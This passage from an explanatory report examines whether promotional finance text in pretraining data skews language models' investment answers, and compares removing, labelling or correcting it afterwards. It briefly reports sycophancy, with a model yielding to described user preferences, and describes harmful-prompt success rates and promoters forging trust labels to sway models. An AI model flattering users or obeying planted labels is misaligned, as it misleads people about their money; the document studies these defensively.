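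With k training runs for each training set and n prompts per run, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √{(2/k) × [σ² + p(1 − p)/n]}

Here p is the share of one-sided answers, and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. Adding prompts reduces the second term but does not change σ. The table shows roughly how many runs per training set it would take to detect the same five-point fall.

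| Spread between runs (σ) | 900 prompts per run | 9,000 prompts per run |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 2 | 1 |
| 3 points | 7 | 6 |
| 4.4 points | 14 | 13 |

These are minimums, and small samples need one or two more runs. A single run per training set is never enough in practice because σ can't be estimated from one run.

Nobody knows σ for one-sided financial answers, and results on other tasks vary. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed had average test scores within 0.5 points of one another, but the apparent effect of the treatment on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. The 4.4 in the table comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which estimated it from three fine-tuning runs. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so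 three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread.

What models say about obscure coins may vary especially widely between training seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds agreed less about rare words than common ones. Whole training runs can also go wrong. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, identified outliers among 50 pretraining runs of small models.

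A reasonable start would be eight runs per training set, or 32 in total. If each run took as much processor time as the largest model in the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, and each server node had eight graphics processors, the total would be about 9,200 processor-hours, less than half the time used for one run by Tice and colleagues. The analysis could use the method in *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which repeatedly resamples both the training runs and the test questions so that the margin of error reflects both.

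### What would each result mean?

The three accounts of how promotion might affect a model predict different results when researchers remove it.

| Account | Expected result of removing promotion | Most useful extra test |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Answers improve mainly for products on the removed pages, however the user words the question | Ask about similar products that nobody promoted |
| A promoter's voice | Answers also improve for invented products, especially when the user writes like a promoter | Ask the same question in neutral and promotional language |
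| Learning which sources to trust | Answers change little, and the model may become easier to fool | Paste an advertisement into the prompt |

Doubling the promotional text should have the opposite effect under the first two accounts and do little harm under the third. If removing random finance text changes the answers as much as removing promotion does, the cause is probably the amount of financial text. If a difference appears in the base models and disappears after post-training, promotion affects the base model, but this kind of post-training keeps the effect from reaching users.

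A statistically insignificant result would not refute the hypothesis, because the experiment might have been too small. Researchers would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) tries such tests on real models, including 1,000 small image networks that differ only in their seed. With eight runs per training set and a spread of 3 points, the 90% interval around the difference in one-sided answers would be about ±2.9 points. An estimate near zero could then rule out a five-point effect but not a two-point one.

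The whole hypothesis would fail for models of this size and post-training if removing promotional text had no meaningful effect on any of the three outcomes compared with removing random finance text, and doubling the promotional text did no harm. The researchers would first have to show that their tests can detect the problem, which they could do by fine-tuning a copy of one model on sales pitches and checking that its scores get worse.

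### Would the results carry over to leading models?

Small models are often a good guide to which training data works best in larger ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), changes in training data had similar effects on models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, though the similarity depended on the test. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 training collections and found that rankings at 150 million parameters predicted the better collection at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons, versus 50% by guessing. Both studies measured general performance, so their results may not hold for honesty about money.

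Even for general performance, the best choice of training data can change with model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that unfiltered web text beat filtered text only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough, so filtering would have looked better in an experiment on small models alone.

The brand experiment shows why the effect should be tested after post-training. At the highest dose, base models of all five sizes shifted by similar amounts, but post-training removed more of the shift from the larger ones. If that trend continues, a harmful effect at 1.3 billion parameters could be negligible in a leading model. Larger models were also better at learning which sources were reliable. However, the elasticity experiments suggest that scale could make the effect more persistent, since larger models returned more strongly to their pretraining behaviour after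 further fine-tuning.

Researchers could repeat the experiment at 150 million and 400 million parameters to see whether the effect grows or shrinks, then train a few models at 7 billion to check whether the trend continues. They could also give the same base models several kinds of post-training, which takes far less compute than pretraining them again. If the effect persists after one kind of post-training but disappears after another, no result from small models could show what happens in a commercial chatbot whose post-training is secret.

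## Is it better to remove promotional text, label it or correct the model afterwards?

Labelling promotional text is probably a better general remedy than removing it, because a model can then learn what a sales pitch looks like without treating it as ordinary advice. Removal suits narrower jobs, such as deleting hundreds of near-copies of one press release. Developers need post-training in either case, but it can't supply facts missing from the pretraining data. No study appears to have compared the three remedies on finance promotion, so this judgement rests on experiments with toxic language, hazardous biology and other kinds of text.

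### How many innocent pages would a filter remove?

General quality filters are a poor substitute for one built to catch a particular kind of text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality filter modelled on Wikipedia and found that it kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

To build a filter for finance promotion, a developer could train a small classifier on pages that people have marked as promotional or not. Pages need to be marked individually because a newspaper's sponsored articles share a domain with its reporting. The examples should include honest pages that resemble promotion, such as fee schedules and fraud warnings that quote the fraudster. The test pages should come from sites absent from the training data, as in *TRACE* (2025), which describes a small model that scores the reliability of web text. Otherwise the classifier could score well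 by memorising known sites and then miss promotional pages on a promoter's new domain.

Even a good classifier removes many innocent pages when promotion is rare. The innocent share of the removed text is:

innocent share = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb]

Here b is the share of pages that are promotional, r is the recall, or the share of promotional pages that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate, or the share of non-promotional pages that it flags. The table gives results for a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on a million pages. It sets b to 1.5%, the earlier estimate of finance promotion's share of tokens before quality filtering, and assumes that its share of pages is the same.

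| | Promotional | Innocent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 13,500 | 49,250 | 62,750 |
| Kept | 1,500 | 935,750 | 937,250 |
| **All pages** | **15,000** | **985,000** | **1,000,000** |

The filter reduces promotion from 1.5% of the collection to 0.16%, but about 78% of the pages it removes aren't promotional. Losing 5% of the non-promotional pages at random would matter little to a developer. However, the filter would wrongly remove finance pages more often than recipes, because finance pages look more like promotion. If finance makes up 7.5% of the million pages, about 60,000 of them are non-promotional finance pages. In the worst case, where every false positive is one of these, the filter would delete 82% of the non-promotional writing about money.

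Sorting pages by topic first would help a lot. If only finance pages went to the promotion classifier, the same 5% error rate would remove 3,000 non-promotional pages, or 18% of the removed text. But the error rate on finance pages would probably be higher than 5%, and at 20% the non-promotional share would be 47%. Filtering promotion before applying a quality classifier also helps, because once the quality classifier has cut promotion to about 0.4% of the text, the original error rates would make 93% of the removed pages non-promotional.

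Two reasonable filters may also remove different text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, one toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. One word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A finance filter could have similar side effects, such as removing fraud victims' reports that quote the seller.

### What has targeted filtering achieved?

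O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, provide the best evidence that removal can work. They tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their full filter had two stages:

1. Software searched each document for a list of technical terms. Nearly 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of them to need a closer look.
2. A classifier read the remaining documents and removed those that it scored as too risky.

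The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

The filtered models scored at about chance on hazardous biology questions without a list of answers to choose from. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models protected only by post-training could withstand.

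However, the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, removing promotional text from the training data would not stop a chatbot from repeating a promotional page it had just fetched.

Promotional finance text is also harder to filter than virology text. Few ordinary pages contain several technical terms from virology, whereas a sponsored article, a news report and a regulator's warning about the same coin share most of their vocabulary. A word list could find pages about crypto, but separating promotion from the rest would depend almost entirely on the classifier.

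### Facts and manners of speaking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They offer this hypothesis to explain why other researchers' filtered models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones.

Promotional text contains both specific claims and a style of persuasion. A presale token's target price and supposed partners may appear only on its promoters' pages, in which case a model trained without those pages would not learn them. The style is much more widespread. Advertisements for mattresses and diet pills also hurry the reader and leave out the drawbacks, and a finance filter would not remove them.

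Removing text can change a model's tendencies as well as the facts it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing most discussion of AI made a base model less likely to choose misaligned actions.

### Could a model need to see some sales pitches?

An older argument for keeping bad text in training data compares models to people, who can read a racist article without adopting its views. If models could also understand a text and decide to disregard it, developers could train them on dirtier data, and the models would know what to avoid. That ability would be useful, but the argument doesn't show that training on bad text produces it.

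*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the argument. The researchers scored web pages for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then had safety training, followed by ordinary training on school mathematics. Prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model trained on unselected text and 43.8% against the model trained only on the safest pages. The researchers think the second model did worse because it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. The safest pages also covered a narrower range of subjects, which could have contributed.

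The equivalent worry in finance is that the model won't recognise a sales pitch when a user pastes one in. This seems most likely if a careless filter also removes journalism and regulators' warnings that describe such pitches. A model could learn the warning signs from those pages without training on thousands of real advertisements.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument more directly by adding bad text. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. 4chan's share ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained each version twice. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to toxicity. The table shows toxicity on one test, on a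 scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic but made every correction more effective. Weak steering of the model trained on 4chan text reduced toxicity further than strong steering of the model trained without it, and did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The benefit of steering was greatest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and shrank at higher proportions.

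Li and colleagues explain this through the way a model stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each direction v has length 1, so if a model's toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with its direction for a harmless concept, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the harmless direction. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is 3 units. In a toy model, a concept's overlap with other concepts fell as researchers added more examples of it.

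Promotional text, like toxic text, has a recognisable style, so a model might also develop a clearer concept of a sales pitch by reading more of them. But filtered web data still contains plenty of advertising and very little text that resembles 4chan, so the model probably has a good concept of a sales pitch already, which weakens the case for adding more. Promotion also makes factual claims, and steering a model away from a salesperson's tone wouldn't correct the false ones, such as a claim that a token has a partnership when it never did.

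Li and colleagues measured toxicity and general ability but not honesty, and they call for tests of other traits. Their result is a reason not to remove every sales pitch, though it doesn't show how many a developer should keep.

### Training with labels

Labelling keeps promotional text in the training data but marks it, so the model can learn how promoters write and developers can then ask for a different kind of text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early version in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters. They scored each sentence with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. To generate text, they prompted the trained model with the "good" marker.

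In one study, marking the training text reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. Filtering was also effective, but in two of the three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method. The tasks covered toxicity, personal information and the style of computer code, so the study doesn't show that a marker can make a model honest.

If each document is labeled by type of source, the model no longer has to infer the type from the wording. In the earlier example, a model that assigned an 80% probability to the writer being a promoter called a token a good investment with probability 0.74. With perfect labels and a request for independent text, the 0.74 would fall to 0.10, the rate among independent writers.

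With the classifier from the filtering example, the probability would be about 0.34. If 80 of 100 pages about the token were promotional, the classifier would miss eight of them and correctly pass 19 independent pages, so 30% of the pages marked as independent would still be promotional. Removing the flagged pages would leave the same 27 pages and give the same probability. However, mislabelling an independent page does less harm than removing it, because the page stays in the collection and the model can still learn facts from it.

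### Can a web address serve as the label?

A page's address is the easiest label to obtain because every crawl already records it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that models trained with domain names also became easier to steer. When the researchers put Wikipedia's address before a prompt, the model wrote less toxic text. On a test of common knowledge, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. An invented address that sounded like a quiz site also helped on some tests.

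The researchers left the addresses out of the last 10% of training because a model that had always seen them did worse without them. Addresses scrambled into meaningless codes still helped, so addresses apparently help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. *MAPLE* (2026) found that including addresses when training models on news gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying them only at answer time.

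Labelling pages by source has a serious weakness for promotional content, because a newspaper's sponsored articles would carry the same label as its own reporting. If a financial chatbot put the newspaper's web address before every question, its answers might even draw on the sponsored articles. Labels for financial pages should therefore describe each page's purpose, with the web address as a supplement.

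Studies disagree about whether such labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses made training faster, whereas quality scores and labels for topic and format did not. *Beyond URLs* found that detailed quality scores did help, though using them alongside addresses gave no extra benefit. A simple yes-or-no label for promotion might not speed up training, but a label can improve control over what a model writes without making it learn faster. Korbak and colleagues, for example, reduced toxicity with only two markers.

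Labels can also create new problems, such as a model that may trust unlabelled text too much. In one of the tests by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a model absorbed definitions marked with a new tag better than those marked with a tag that had always been reliable. The researchers couldn't explain this effect, and it disappeared when they combined the two training stages. If the same effect occurs with web pages, a promoter whose page escapes the classifier could gain more influence than a known reliable source.

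*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a model may follow a reliable label too closely. The experiments mark one answer to a multiple-choice question with a cue, vary how often the cue is right, and measure how often the model follows it. A promoter might exploit this tendency by inserting the "independent" label into a page, so software should remove imitation labels from web pages and users' prompts.

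Developers could also use labels to investigate a model's answers. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model that learns a tag for each of its training datasets. In debugging mode, it gives an answer along with the tag of the dataset that the answer seems to reflect. If a developer had put finance promotion in its own dataset, the tag could show when an answer resembled that material. The model predicts the tag, so it would suggest a source without proving it.

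### Adding text that answers the promoters

Developers can also keep promotional pages and add text that contradicts or explains them. In the earlier example of an obscure token, 250 promotional pages and 50 independent ones gave the promoters' version a probability of 83%. Adding 200 distinct pages of independent criticism would reduce that to 50%. Regulators' warnings are good material, but regulators rarely publish 200 pages about one token, and deduplication would probably remove extra copies of a single warning.

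Explaining how sales pitches work may be more practical. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite risky web pages to explain the dangers, which reduced the success rate of harmful prompts from 38.8% to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered the rate to 25.1%, and adding articles about why the behaviour was harmful lowered it to 20.0%. A finance version could turn an article promoting PEPS into a lesson on why a buyer can't judge the token's value from a target price of $35.

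Paraphrasing left most brand claims in place in the experiment by Graf and colleagues. The rewriting instructions should therefore require the new page to identify the seller and the claims that lack evidence.

Adding deliberately false text is a worse idea. O'Brien and colleagues added incorrect biology to the late stage of pretraining to try to crowd out dangerous knowledge. It gave no convincing benefit beyond filtering, and further training on the false text often improved the filtered models' scores on questions about hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the false documents were too inconsistent with one another to create coherent beliefs. Invented bad news about a crypto token might fail in the same way, and it would be dishonest even if it worked.

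### Correcting the model afterwards

Developers can address overconfidence directly in post-training by rewarding accurate probabilities, for example with the negative of the Brier score. The average reward is then highest when the model states the true probability, and overstating confidence lowers it.

Correcting a model by training it on real outcomes is harder in finance because many outcomes depend on the same market. Suppose a developer trains a model on a period when 70% of coins rose, and the model learns to predict a 70% chance of a rise for every coin. If only 30% rise in the next period, its Brier score will be 0.37, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. The training questions should therefore cover several rising and falling markets, but crypto's short history includes only a few.

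To reduce sycophancy, developers could ask the model each question in both a neutral and an enthusiastic tone and reward it for giving equally strong warnings. They should also test other kinds of pressure, since in Zhao and colleagues' tests GPT-5.2 withstood direct contradiction but gave way when given a description of the user's preferences.

Training a model to warn can also make it too cautious, and the models in Powdthavee's study were already more cautious about index funds than human advisers. A developer should therefore reward models for recommending sound investments as well as for warning about bad ones.

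Later training can undo a correction. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, a model with ordinary pretraining looked safe after safety training, but the success rate of harmful prompts nearly quadrupled after it was trained further on school mathematics. The rate changed little for models with safer pretraining. Labels were also more durable when they were added during pretraining. After the mathematics training, harmful prompts succeeded about 8% of the time when pretraining had included warning tags, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in post-training.

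Korbak and colleagues likewise found that starting early worked better. On the test for personal information, models trained with markers throughout had an average score of 0.0013, where lower is better. The best score was 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through training and 0.0023 when it began in the last 10%. These models were tiny, and post-training has improved a great deal since 2023, so the gap may not be the same size in current models.

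Correction still has a large practical advantage because a developer can repeat it without another pretraining run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection trained a separate safety model from the same base, then taught the final model to combine the safety model's behaviour with that of a more capable model. A company could train a cautious financial adviser in the same way.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

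The best remedy depends on how promotion affects a model. The table uses the three accounts described earlier.

| If the main cause is | Most suitable remedy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated claims about a product | Remove near-copies and add independent reporting | The filter also removes honest pages about the product |
| A promoter's voice | Label promotional pages and train the assistant to answer as a careful adviser | A later round of training brings the voice back |
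| Poor judgement about sources | Label each page's purpose and origin | The model trusts a wrong or forged label |

If models already learn to discount promoters' claims, it may be best to leave promotional text in the training data, since removing it could take away the examples they learn from.

Common Crawl can help by preserving evidence of a page's purpose. It stores each page's address and original HTML, which sometimes marks links as sponsored. Deleting promotional text from the archive would be a poor choice, because researchers who study advertising and fraud also use it.

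Model developers have the most options because they control text extraction, filtering and both stages of training. They could start by copying sponsorship notices into a label before extraction discards them. Some already use targeted filters. Reflection's safety filters for Beam covered personal data and sexual content, and the company plans more specific filters for individual harms.

A bank or broker that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can't change the model's pretraining. It can write better instructions, or fine-tune an open model, and test the result. It can also correct the confidence that customers see. If the model has been right on 60% of the past claims it made with 90% confidence, the chatbot can display 60% instead, at least until the market changes.
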